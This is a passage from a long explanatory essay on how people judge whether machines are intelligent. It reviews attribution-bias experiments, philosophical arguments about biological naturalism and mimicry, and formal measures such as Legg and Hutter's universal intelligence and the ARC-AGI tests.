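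These experiments measured quality, enjoyment, meaning, trust and perceived empathy rather than whether the writer was intelligent, much as Santoro and Monin measured opinions about what is essential to being human. It can also be reasonable to care who made something. A letter of condolence means more if a friend spent an evening writing it, even if a chatbot would have produced the same words. Somebody can enjoy a poem less after learning that no person lived through what it describes, without being mistaken about the poem. A lower rating for quality is harder to justify, since the words have not changed.

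### Irony, mistakes and bad arguments

Judging irony is closer to judging intelligence, because the same words can be a joke or a blunder depending on what the speaker understood. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, had 59 Mandarin speakers read short written dialogues. In one, somebody says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" The researchers told 30 participants that a person had written the replies and the other 29 that an AI companion had. Afterwards, the participants reread the dialogues and classified the replies that did not fit.

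| How participants read the mismatched replies | From a person | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 842 (70%) | 634 (55%) |
| Misunderstanding | 177 (15%) | 455 (39%) |

The percentages are shares of all the ironic dialogues that each group read. Brain recordings were consistent with these percentages. A late response that researchers associate with working out non-literal meaning was weaker when the supposed speaker was an AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

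This could be prejudice or good sense. Anyone who has used a chatbot has seen one misread a message, whereas adults rarely think fried chicken is healthy. If AIs do make more errors of this kind, an odd reply from an AI is more likely to be a mistake than the same reply from a person. Maudlin makes this point when he says that knowing how a machine was made is evidence. The participants also did not treat the label as decisive, since they still read more than half of the AI's replies as irony. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could first show participants a hundred exchanges in which the AI understood everything. If participants were relying on its error rate, they should then read the chicken remark as irony about as often as they would from a person. If they still called it a misunderstanding more often, the AI's error rate would not be the reason.

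In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) came closer still to testing how people judge reasoning. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, on a scale of 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that people should keep doing something because they always have. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels at all.

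Participants rated the fallacious comments 3.35 on average when they thought a person had written them, 2.53 when they thought an AI had, and 2.40 when they saw no label. The human label therefore made people more lenient, and the AI label did not make them harsher. People who saw a human label, with or without a mention of AI assistance, finished about three minutes sooner than the rest, so they may have been reading less carefully. Labels made hardly any difference to the ratings of comments without a fallacy, so participants in this experiment did not mark down sound reasoning when they thought an AI had produced it.

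### Guessing the maker from the work

In everyday life, pictures and poems often come without a reliable label, so people guess who made them. In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them made with AI, and asked readers which ones a person had made. The typical reader got 60% right. The blog also asked readers for their favourite picture. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of all 11,123 participants in *Beauty Is Human*.

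The 9,152 people who had judged their own favourite were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how human each picture looked to people in general and how often each person said "human". They called their favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while everybody else said so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The pattern held for all 50 pictures and was about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones, so recognising famous paintings can't fully explain it.

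Several things could explain this. People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. A picture that seems full of intention could encourage both reactions. People may also want their answers to be consistent, since they named their favourite after making all 50 guesses.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested whether the order mattered by reanalysing an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems, five of them AI-written, and guessed each poem's author only after rating it. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a person had written a poem for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point scale. The pattern therefore does not depend on guessing first, although readers may well form a suspicion while reading. Readers also rated the AI poems higher on average, so anyone who took quality as a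 sign of a human author would often have been wrong.

Wheatley's manuscript seems to have met a similar reaction in London, where people who saw it would not believe that a black person had written it. Guessing who made a work from a belief about who could have made it protects that belief from counterexamples. Someone who thinks machines can't make emotionally moving pictures, and assumes that a person made any picture that moves them, will never notice a counterexample unless told who made it.

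The blog's quiz shows how to test such a belief. Someone who says that AI art always leaves them cold can choose a favourite picture before learning who made it. Of those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture, compared with 60% of its greatest admirers. Choosing at random would have given 52%. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI-made favourite and believed that a person had made it. The participants were readers of one blog, and the AI pictures were probably much better than average because people who make AI art had submitted them. The results are therefore weak evidence about typical AI art, but one good picture is enough to refute the claim that machines can't make any.

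### Models that rate the news

Gilestro thinks researchers can make the same kind of mistake. His example is *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which compared six language models with people at rating the reliability of news outlets. By his account, the models agreed with experts 85–97% of the time, while people without special training did no better than chance. Yet the researchers described the models' success as "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification, and wrote only that the people used "different and less consistent indicators". He concludes that the researchers judged the results by who produced them, treating the models' success as fake and excusing the people's poor performance.

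The first version of *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025) gave three models the text of 2,302 news outlets' homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. It compared their answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate outlets by fixed criteria. The models' 85–97% agreement with NewsGuard covers only the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable, and a model that called every outlet unreliable would have scored 100% on that measure. GPT-4o mini also rejected a third of the outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, so its average over the two kinds was at most about 82%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

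The researchers also had a reason to suspect that the models were relying on wording. All three rejected reliable right-leaning outlets much more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. When asked which words on a page had influenced them, they often listed terms such as "trump" and "deep state" for the outlets they rejected. A system that judged reliability by political vocabulary would make this kind of mistake. This is evidence about the models' method, and it doesn't depend on their being machines. It isn't proof, because a model's list of influential words may not reflect how it reached its answer, and unreliable outlets may use those words more often.

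Loru and colleagues were also more careful than Gilestro suggests. They wrote that the models "may rely on lexical associations", but he leaves out the "may" when he quotes them.

His criticism fits some of the team's later writing better. In an essay for *Scientific American*, a member of the team writes, "Where a human judges, a model correlates." *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies outright that language models form beliefs or models of the world. Ratings of news outlets can't establish that they form neither, and the network that learned the Othello board is evidence against the claim about models of the world.

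That sentence is hard to reconcile with the human results. Gilestro quotes the finding that people classified reliable and unreliable outlets "with roughly equal probability", so they failed at the task, whatever indicators they used. NewsGuard's staff check, for example, whether an outlet corrects its errors. In the basic version of the task, the models had little chance to verify such things because they saw only a homepage, where they may not be visible. The experiment therefore shows a difference between experts who follow a procedure and models that have to judge from a page of headlines, not that people in general judge while machines only correlate.

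A more direct experiment would change the wording of a homepage without changing its claims. The researchers could rewrite a reliable outlet's headlines in a sensational style and an unreliable outlet's headlines in a calm one, then show both versions to models, untrained readers and NewsGuard's staff. If the models changed their verdicts and the people mostly did not, that would support the charge that the models judge by style. If untrained readers changed their verdicts as often as the models did, anyone who called the models' judgments simulated because they depend on style would have to call the readers' judgments simulated too.

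## The claim that only living things can be intelligent

One way to avoid that conclusion is to say that readers are alive and models are not. On this view, a reader who goes by style is judging, though badly, and a computer that does the same isn't judging at all. The criterion is easy to apply, since chatbots are obviously not alive. But it rules out every chatbot, whatever the chatbot does, so it is a test of intelligence only if being alive has something to do with being intelligent. Being alive is clearly not enough to make something intelligent, since grass is alive and isn't intelligent.

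The claim can mean two different things. It may mean that living tissue does something that intelligence requires and that silicon chips cannot do. Whoever makes this claim can say what that something is, and the claim would be false if a silicon chip did it. But some people hold that a silicon machine would not be intelligent even if it did everything that living tissue does, so nothing the machine did could prove them wrong.

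### What living tissue might do

John Searle, who devised the Chinese room, did not think only living things could have minds. He wrote that people are machines that think, that an artificial nervous system close enough to ours would think too, and that one with a different chemistry might. He denied only that running a program is enough for thought. In one example, a man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes so that the flow reproduces the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity without its causal powers.

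Searle compared the question of which other materials could produce understanding to the question of whether a chemical unlike chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. Chemists could answer the second question by experiment because they know what photosynthesis produces. They could put a new compound in water, add carbon dioxide, shine a light on it and measure the sugar and oxygen. Searle names no such product for understanding, so his claim doesn't specify a test for other materials.

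Searle also remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* answered this kind of comparison by saying that a simulated calculator really does add numbers. Much of what people call intelligence is like the calculator in this respect. A simulated chess player makes real chess moves, and a proof is just as valid if a simulated mathematician wrote it. It is much less clear whether a simulated brain would feel anything.

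Neuroscientist Anil Seth, a prominent defender of biological naturalism, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He treats intelligence as a separate matter, asking whether AI systems could be "not only intelligent, but also conscious". Anyone who cites him against machine intelligence must therefore also defend the premise that nothing can be intelligent without being conscious.

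Seth's position is also less absolute than some headlines suggest, such as Gardels's (2026) *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. Seth thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely on current paths but becomes more plausible the more AI resembles a brain or a living thing. He told *Nautilus* that he doesn't think simulating a brain on today's computers is the same as building a conscious system, but that he "might be wrong."

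He can also point to things that living tissue does. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* gives the example of neurons that interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism too. Biologists can investigate this claim, but it may not separate the living from the non-living. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's paper, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If a machine could also have these properties, they matter because of what they do, and being alive is only the usual way to get them.

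### Putnam's two androids

The philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *Robots* (1964), discussed an argument he had heard from another philosopher, Paul Ziff. Ziff started from the premise that only living things can be conscious. He said we find out whether a thing is alive by looking at its structure, not its behaviour. If a flower in your garden turned out to contain gears and tiny furnaces, you would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Ziff concluded that a robot, which is also a mechanism, isn't alive and so can't be conscious.

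Putnam asked what Ziff would say about two androids with the same psychology, programmed to the same extent by the same designer. One is made of soft material like protoplasm and the other of hardware. Ziff might have to call the soft one a living, conscious being and the hard one a machine, but Putnam did not believe that the meaning of "alive" forces anyone to say this. He suggested that structure determines whether a plant is alive because plants don't do much, but that behaviour and its organisation matter more when something acts like an animal.

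He had a similar answer for people who deny that a robot is conscious because somebody designed it. We might one day discover that somebody designed us, and their argument would then imply that we are not conscious.

Putnam thought that the arguments for and against robot consciousness both failed, and that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". If people had to decide, he preferred to count such robots as conscious, because he thought discriminating by the "softness" or "hardness" of body parts was as silly as discriminating by skin colour. *Putnam's Problem of the Robot and Extended Minds* objects that this would make the category of conscious things too broad to mean much. That is a fair objection to calling everything conscious whenever we are in doubt, but Putnam was considering only robots that match a human being's whole psychology, which very few things do.

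Putnam later turned against functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do. Closer To Truth's *Putnam's Machine Functionalism* lists a 1988 chapter called "Why Functionalism Didn't Work". But his comparison of the androids doesn't depend on that theory, because he only asks what difference the softness makes.

Questions about intelligence are easier to settle than questions about consciousness. An experimenter could give both androids the same hundred unfamiliar problems. If the soft one solved many more, its material would apparently be helping, and engineers could try to find out how. If the two did equally well on these problems and on every other task, a person who called only the soft one intelligent would be telling us how they use the word.

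### Fool's gold

Chen and colleagues argued in Nature that language models already have general intelligence. The philosopher Edward Feser replied in Catholic World Report with *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He thinks that defining general intelligence by the tasks a system can do, as they did, is like defining gold as a yellow metal. A miner who relied on that definition could not show that he had found gold rather than pyrite, or fool's gold, even if he had. Feser argues that a mere simulation of intelligence would likewise fit Chen and colleagues' definition, so they have assumed what they set out to prove.

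He is right about the miner, but the miner has better tests. Gold is about four times as dense as pyrite. It leaves a yellow streak on unglazed porcelain, while pyrite leaves a greenish-black one, and it flattens under a hammer, while pyrite shatters. People could use these independent properties to tell the two apart without knowing what gold essentially is, long before anyone knew that a gold atom has 79 protons.

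To use the comparison against machines, Feser needs a test for intelligence like the hammer test for gold. He says intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically from one proposition to another. In his view, mathematics, language and science follow from this ability, just as water is clear and liquid because of its chemical composition. An examiner could test for this ability by inventing a concept, defining it in a paragraph, and asking people and machines to sort fifty new cases, state some general facts about the concept, and work out what follows from those facts.

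Feser would not accept a machine's good score as evidence of intelligence. He writes that more data or a better algorithm would yield only "a more convincing simulation". Yet he does count bad scores against machines, since he says that programs reveal their lack of understanding when somebody trips them up. A test that a machine fails whatever its score cannot show whether the machine is intelligent. Von Osten's friends made the opposite mistake with the horse Hans, counting his right answers and excusing his wrong ones.

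Feser's other example of a lookalike is heavy water, which is clear and liquid like ordinary water but contains a heavier form of hydrogen. There is also a test for this one, since an ice cube made of heavy water sinks in ordinary water.

Feser argues that tests cannot settle whether computers are intelligent. He compares computers to stage magicians such as Penn and Teller. We know without weighing the evidence that the magicians aren't doing real magic, because sleight of hand couldn't produce it however well they performed. Computers, he says, respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings, so they couldn't produce real intelligence either.

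Like Floridi's argument about meaning, this one would also rule out brains, since nerve cells respond only to physical signals too. Feser, who wrote a book on human nature called *Immortal Souls*, may accept that nerve cells alone are not enough. His objection would then apply to any purely physical mechanism, living or not, and would have little to do with silicon.

### Synthetic diamonds

The philosopher John Haugeland compared machine intelligence to simulated and synthetic diamonds. Cubic zirconia is a simulated diamond, which looks like diamond but is a different substance. A diamond grown in a laboratory is synthetic, because people made it, but it is a real diamond, with the same carbon in the same crystal structure. A jeweller can identify the zirconia with a probe that measures how well a stone conducts heat, and the synthetic diamond will pass. Machine intelligence could turn out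 to be simulated, like the zirconia, or real, like the synthetic diamond.

A well-equipped laboratory can usually tell a lab-grown diamond from a mined one by traces of how each formed, but the lab-grown diamond is still a real diamond. Similarly, it is easy to find differences between a machine and a brain, but a difference can show that the machine's intelligence is fake only if it matters to intelligence.

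The comparison can't show which differences those are. Something is a diamond because of its material, so if intelligence were like diamond, silicon could be the wrong material for it. But a quartz watch is a real clock, although it has no pendulum, because it does what a clock does. Origin can matter too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that a chemically perfect copy of Château Latour would still be a fake, whereas vodka is real whoever makes it. Shevlin draws a related distinction between "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, and "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which depend on it much less. Someone who thinks intelligence is like diamond or Château Latour should give a reason, since people already call crows, octopuses and committees intelligent without considering what they are made of.

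### The mimicry trap

Gilestro calls one way of refusing evidence the mimicry trap, and says it has three elements. First, a person is already committed to the view that a certain kind of thing cannot have some mental capacity. Then the thing does something that would count as evidence of that capacity if anyone else did it. Finally, the person reclassifies the evidence as imitation, simulation or surface pattern, and so keeps the original view. Each element can be reasonable by itself. A person is in the trap when they would reclassify any evidence there could be.

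He offers seven questions for detecting it. A bad answer to any of the first three is enough to diagnose it. The other four identify only symptoms, which count when somebody relies on them heavily.

| Test | Question for the sceptic | Is one bad answer enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | Yes |
| Invisible absence | Are you saying that something unobservable is missing? | Yes |
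| Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion follow from what the thing is, whatever it does? | Yes |
| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to people? | No |
| Goalposts | Did you change the criterion after something met it? | No |
| Mechanism | Do you object to how it was done, and not to what was done? | No |
| Contamination | Do you treat having learned something as a disqualification? | No |

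It is reasonable to ask whether an exam question appeared in a model's training data, and researchers can check by testing the model on new questions. But the fact that a model learned from text is not a good reason to dismiss every correct answer it gives, since people learn from text too.

The claim that no silicon machine could be intelligent, whatever it did, fails the test of ontological precedence by its wording. But Gilestro is too strict in treating one such failure as enough to diagnose a fallacy. A bicycle isn't a mammal, whatever it does, and saying so is not a fallacy, because "mammal" is a word for a kind of animal. Somebody could decide to use "intelligent" in the same way, which would be the kind of decision Putnam described. They would commit the fallacy only if they then presented that decision as a discovery about what machines can do.

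### An essence that makes no difference

Gilestro's main argument concerns people who say that a machine lacks some inner essence, such as "real" understanding, that has no effect on anything we could observe. He shows with probabilities that no evidence could tell us whether the essence is present. Let *p* be how confident you are that a machine has the essence before you see some evidence. Let *a* be the probability of that evidence if the machine has the essence, and *b* its probability if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, your confidence afterwards should be

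*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that a machine has the essence, and it then solves a hard problem. If the essence has no observable effects, the machine is equally likely to succeed with or without it, so your estimate stays at 5%. It would also stay at 5% after a thousand successes, or if you opened the machine and traced every calculation.

Suppose that a machine with the essence solves such problems 80% of the time and one without it only 20% of the time. If you start out 5% confident that a machine has the essence, one success should raise your confidence to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. A second, independent success should raise it to about 46%, and a third to about 77%. Three failures instead of three successes would lower it to less than 0.1%.

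The problem with the essence is that it makes no difference to what anyone should expect to observe. Nobody can see electrons or dark matter either, but both affect what physicists should expect their instruments to show. Gilestro invokes Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not assume more things than one needs, and concludes that such an essence serves only to defend a judgment someone had already made.

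He doesn't dwell on it, but by the same calculation, a person who starts out 95% sure that the machine has the essence will also stay at 95% forever. So the argument shows that nobody can learn whether a machine meets this requirement, which makes the requirement useless in a test. It doesn't show that machines have everything that intelligence requires.

It also applies to fewer sceptics than one might think. The things Seth suggests life might contribute have effects that biologists can measure. Even the essence Feser describes has effects in people, because he says that mathematics and science flow from it. To stop a machine's mathematics from counting as evidence, he has to add that computers would produce it even without that essence, because engineers designed them to imitate the results. That is a claim about *b*, and it needs its own evidence.

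### Positions that escape the charge

Gilestro lists seven grounds on which someone could accept all the findings about language models, deny that the models are intelligent in the sense that matters, and still stay out of the trap. Grounding and taking part in social practices have come up already, as conditions for language to mean something. The other five are:

- Agency: a plain language model has no goals of its own and no project that continues from one conversation to the next.
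- Normativity: speakers recognise rules of correct use as rules and can revise them, while a model only produces text that conforms to them.
- Embodiment: bodily life shapes what people mean, so something that never had a body can't mean the same.
- Training objective: learning to predict human conversation may produce a simulator of speakers, not a speaker.
- Evaluation: benchmarks may reward fluency and skill at taking tests more than intelligence.

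He thinks embodiment and social practice are legitimate conditions on meaning or selfhood but mostly lie outside the question of intelligence. There is already evidence on grounding, normativity and the training objective, but it doesn't settle any of them. Objections about agency and evaluation are fair criticisms of particular systems and tests, but anyone who insisted that no system or test could ever answer them would fall back into the trap.

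None of the seven requires living tissue. Embodiment comes closest, and a robot has a body.

An obvious objection is that Gilestro's definition decides the matter in advance as much as the sceptic's does. He defines intelligence by what a system can achieve across many environments, so what the system is made of can't matter. He writes that a system with all the functional marks of intelligence is intelligent by that definition, and that anyone who still denies it "real" intelligence is redefining the word mid-argument. But Feser never accepted Gilestro's definition, so he hasn't redefined anything. Gilestro comes close to the fault he finds in Luciano Floridi, whom he accuses of winning by definition.

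Gilestro denies that he is simply stipulating that functionalism is correct. He asks his opponents to name the further property they require, explain why it belongs to intelligence and not to something else, such as consciousness, and describe what evidence would bear on it. That request is reasonable whether or not one accepts his definition. Under the functional definition, material is irrelevant, but whether a given machine is intelligent remains an open question, and a machine that can't cope with anything new will fail. A definition that requires life rules out every computer in advance, which leaves nothing for an experiment to settle. This makes the functional definition more useful for testing computers, but not more correct as an account of what the word "intelligence" means.

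### Crows and bees

People have not always accepted that animals are intelligent, even though animals are alive. The primatologist Frans de Waal used the word "anthropodenial" for rejecting in advance the idea that animals share humanlike mental features. The philosopher Cameron Buckner named a complementary mistake "anthropofabulation", which is to judge animals against an inflated picture of how people think. Someone who says that a crow is only following a rule of thumb, and forgets how often people do the same, makes this second mistake. The remedy is to give people the same task and see how they do it.

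New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, bend wire into hooks to solve new problems, and use one tool to fetch another. According to Gilestro, critics attributed these abilities to instinct, then to conditioning, then to a specialised adaptation, and it took decades for crows to be widely recognised as causal reasoners.

His other example is bumblebees, whose brains have about a million neurons. (He studies insect cognition and declares an interest.) In a 2017 experiment by Olli Loukola and colleagues, bees learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar by watching another bee do it. The observers then rolled the nearest ball, although the demonstrator had moved one further away. A bee that only copied what it saw would have rolled the distant ball, so the experiment could have been evidence against flexible learning.

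Gilestro concludes that if behaviour is evidence of intelligence in animals with nervous systems very unlike ours, it should also be evidence in silicon. This inference is less direct than he suggests, because the argument he quotes from de Waal was about what to think "if two related species act similarly under similar circumstances". Related species inherit much of their biology from common ancestors, so similar behaviour probably has similar causes. That is a reason to treat a chimpanzee's behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and a weaker reason to treat a bee's that way. Language models are not related to us, but they learned from text we wrote, which can make the same behaviour weaker evidence.

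### Substrate claims that an experiment could test

Suppose someone holds that a brain's ability to learn depends on how its neurons respond to the body's metabolism. Researchers could block that response in mice and test whether the mice still learn a maze. If the mice didn't, the researchers could supply the missing signals from an electronic device. If learning returned, the living process would matter because of the signals, which a machine could also have. If learning never returned, even when the device reproduced every measurable signal, the living cells would apparently be contributing something else, and the claim about living tissue would look much stronger.

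Another claim is that common sense comes from having to keep oneself alive. To test this, an engineer could build two identical robots and train them equally. One would have to find its own power, avoid damage and replace worn parts, while keepers would take care of all this for the other. Both would then do the same chores in twenty unfamiliar kitchens. Anyone who thinks self-preservation matters should predict that the first robot will do clearly better, and should say by how much. If it did, the result would also support Kleiner's point, since a robot that looks after itself still isn't alive.

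The strongest claim is that no non-living system will ever do some particular thing. A single machine that does it would refute the claim, but the claim is hard to confirm because the next machine might succeed. Anyone who makes this claim has to name the thing beforehand and accept the result. Many people would once have named proving a famous theorem as something no machine could do.

### Machines built to show the signs

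The possibility of mimicry is a better reason to distrust a machine's behaviour than the material the machine is made of. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) bases this argument on a theory of mimicry from biology. In the standard example, monarch butterflies are toxic, and birds learn to avoid their distinctive wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern because birds that avoid monarchs then avoid viceroys too. The monarch is the model, the viceroy is the mimic and the bird is the receiver. The model's pattern indicates that it is toxic, but the best explanation of the mimic's pattern is how birds react to the resemblance, so that pattern doesn't show whether the mimic is toxic.

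Schwitzgebel and Pober discuss a toy that says "hello". People who say hello normally intend to greet someone, but the toy says it because a designer knew how children would react to the sound. They argue that language models are mimics in the same sense. Pretraining rewards a model only for matching human text, so if people had written different things about the same world, the model would too. When a chatbot says that it is delighted to help, we therefore can't infer delight as we would from a person.

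With the earlier figures, a sign that appears 80% of the time when a quality is present and 20% of the time when it is absent raises confidence from 5% to 17%. But if you learn that engineers built the system to give that sign 80% of the time whether or not the quality is present, your confidence should stay at 5%. It should not fall to zero, and Schwitzgebel and Pober don't say that it should. A mimic may have the quality, and sometimes having it is the easiest way to give the sign. For example, the obvious way to behave reliably as if you had a long-term memory is to have one.

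They conclude that we should not judge aliens and robots by the same behavioural tests. If aliens arrived in spaceships and greeted us, we should assume by default that they were conscious, because it would be a strange coincidence if almost no other sophisticated creatures in the universe were. We should not make the same assumption about a robot that engineers modelled on us, even if it behaves just as well.

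Li (2025), in *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness*, argues the opposite, much as Turing did in his answer to Geoffrey Jefferson. If a machine were indistinguishable from a person in every observation and interaction, refusing to call it conscious because of its material, its origin or some private inner quality would be a double standard, since we never check these things in other people. This is a good argument against appeals to a private inner quality, but it is weaker against appeals to origin, which Maudlin rightly treats as evidence, because we know that nobody built our neighbours to imitate conscious beings.

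Both papers are about consciousness, and the argument from mimicry is weaker when applied to intelligence. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that a sceptic can use it to doubt that AI is conscious without denying that AI may match or surpass people in overall behavioural sophistication. They also point out that mimicry needs a gap between the sign and what it indicates. If you hold up three fingers and I copy you, I really am holding up three fingers. I only mimic you if the gesture means something further, such as membership of a club I don't belong to. A chatbot's friendly tone leaves such a gap, but a correct solution to a new problem leaves much less of one, because solving new problems is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

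Schwitzgebel and Pober grant that models become less like pure mimics when developers reward them for correct answers or for reaching goals, but they think that what models learned from imitating text still explains most of their output. A model rewarded whenever a program accepts its proof learns to produce valid proofs, whether or not they resemble anything a person wrote.

Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument would apply equally to a living mimic. A parrot is alive, but it may say "Polly wants a cracker" without wanting one. Another parrot, Alex, said "four corner paper" when he saw square pieces of paper. Schwitzgebel and Pober count this as a true signal because the squares he saw explain his words. An experimenter can check for this link in a parrot or a robot by changing the shape of the paper to see whether the words change.

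## Formal definitions and measures of intelligence

Showing a parrot pieces of paper in different shapes can reveal whether its words depend on what it sees, but not how intelligent it is. Some researchers want to measure intelligence with a number, ideally one that also applies to people and machines. They have written definitions exact enough to calculate with, and tests with fixed scoring rules. These are much less vague than informal tests, but the researchers still had to decide what to measure, and they chose very different things.

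### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected experts' informal definitions and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Gilestro's working definition is nearly the same. Legg and Hutter then expressed each part of the sentence mathematically.

An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions. After each action, its environment sends back an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, so nobody has to explain the task in words, which a cat, for example, wouldn't understand. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 90% of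 the time, two heads will come up in 81% of rounds, and an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess to two.

An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards in all possible environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, and Υ(*π*) is its score.
- *μ* is an environment. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
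- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no short program.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

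There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Ockham's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58. Under this weighting, agents that prefer simple hypotheses do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects Ockham's razor as a reason for the weighting.

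### Two agents that change places

Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y. X has a complexity of 3 bits and so a weight of 1/8, while Y has a complexity of 5 bits and a weight of 1/32. Agent A gets a reward of 0.9 in X and 0.2 in Y, so its score is 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119. Agent B gets 0.5 in X and 0.9 in Y, so its score is about 0.091. A is therefore more intelligent by this measure, although B has the higher unweighted average reward. If the two complexities were swapped, B would score about 0.128 and A about 0.053.

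| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score if X is simpler | Score if Y is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.128 |

Such a swap can happen because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in one programming language may take thirty in another. Legg and Hutter must therefore choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language. Changing the machine changes each task's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But a difference of two bits was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B.

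Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. The reference machine in their proof puts almost all the weight on one environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to that strategy and gives no further reward once it deviates. They considered such machines unnatural but had no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. That may be true, but somebody still has to decide which machines are simple.

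Leike and Hutter also point out that a lookup table can score almost as high as the best agent if it stores what that agent would do for a long enough initial period. Ned Block's machine, which he thought had the intelligence of a toaster, could therefore count as highly intelligent under such a definition. This wouldn't trouble Legg and Hutter, who say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside.

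According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure depends almost completely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, to the score. Legg and Hutter wanted narrow machines like Deep Blue to score very low, but the ability to run a hospital would hardly count either, for the same reason. An agent with a high score would have to be a good general learner, though, so it might learn to run a hospital.

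Nobody can calculate an exact score for a real system, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter say they have written a definition, not a practical test, and suggest estimating the score by trying an agent in a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on estimating it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter also suspected that a person might not score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses universal intelligence as a hypothetical scale, and argues that because the scale is continuous, AGI and superintelligence don't need exact thresholds.

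### Learning efficiency and the ARC tests

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because engineers can make a program very good at a game by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice, as they did with Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed a little, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless without its engineers. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first has learned more efficiently.

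His ARC tests, which the ARC Prize foundation now runs, are meant to measure this with unfamiliar puzzles. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

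*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how testers count a system's actions on each level it completes and compare them with a human baseline. They then take a weighted average of the level scores in each game and average the game scores. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time, and the formula squares the ratio of the baseline to the system's action count. A system that takes 100 actions where that person took 10 gets 1% for the level, not 10%. The rule is harsh on people too, since someone who takes 50% more actions than the baseline would get 44%.

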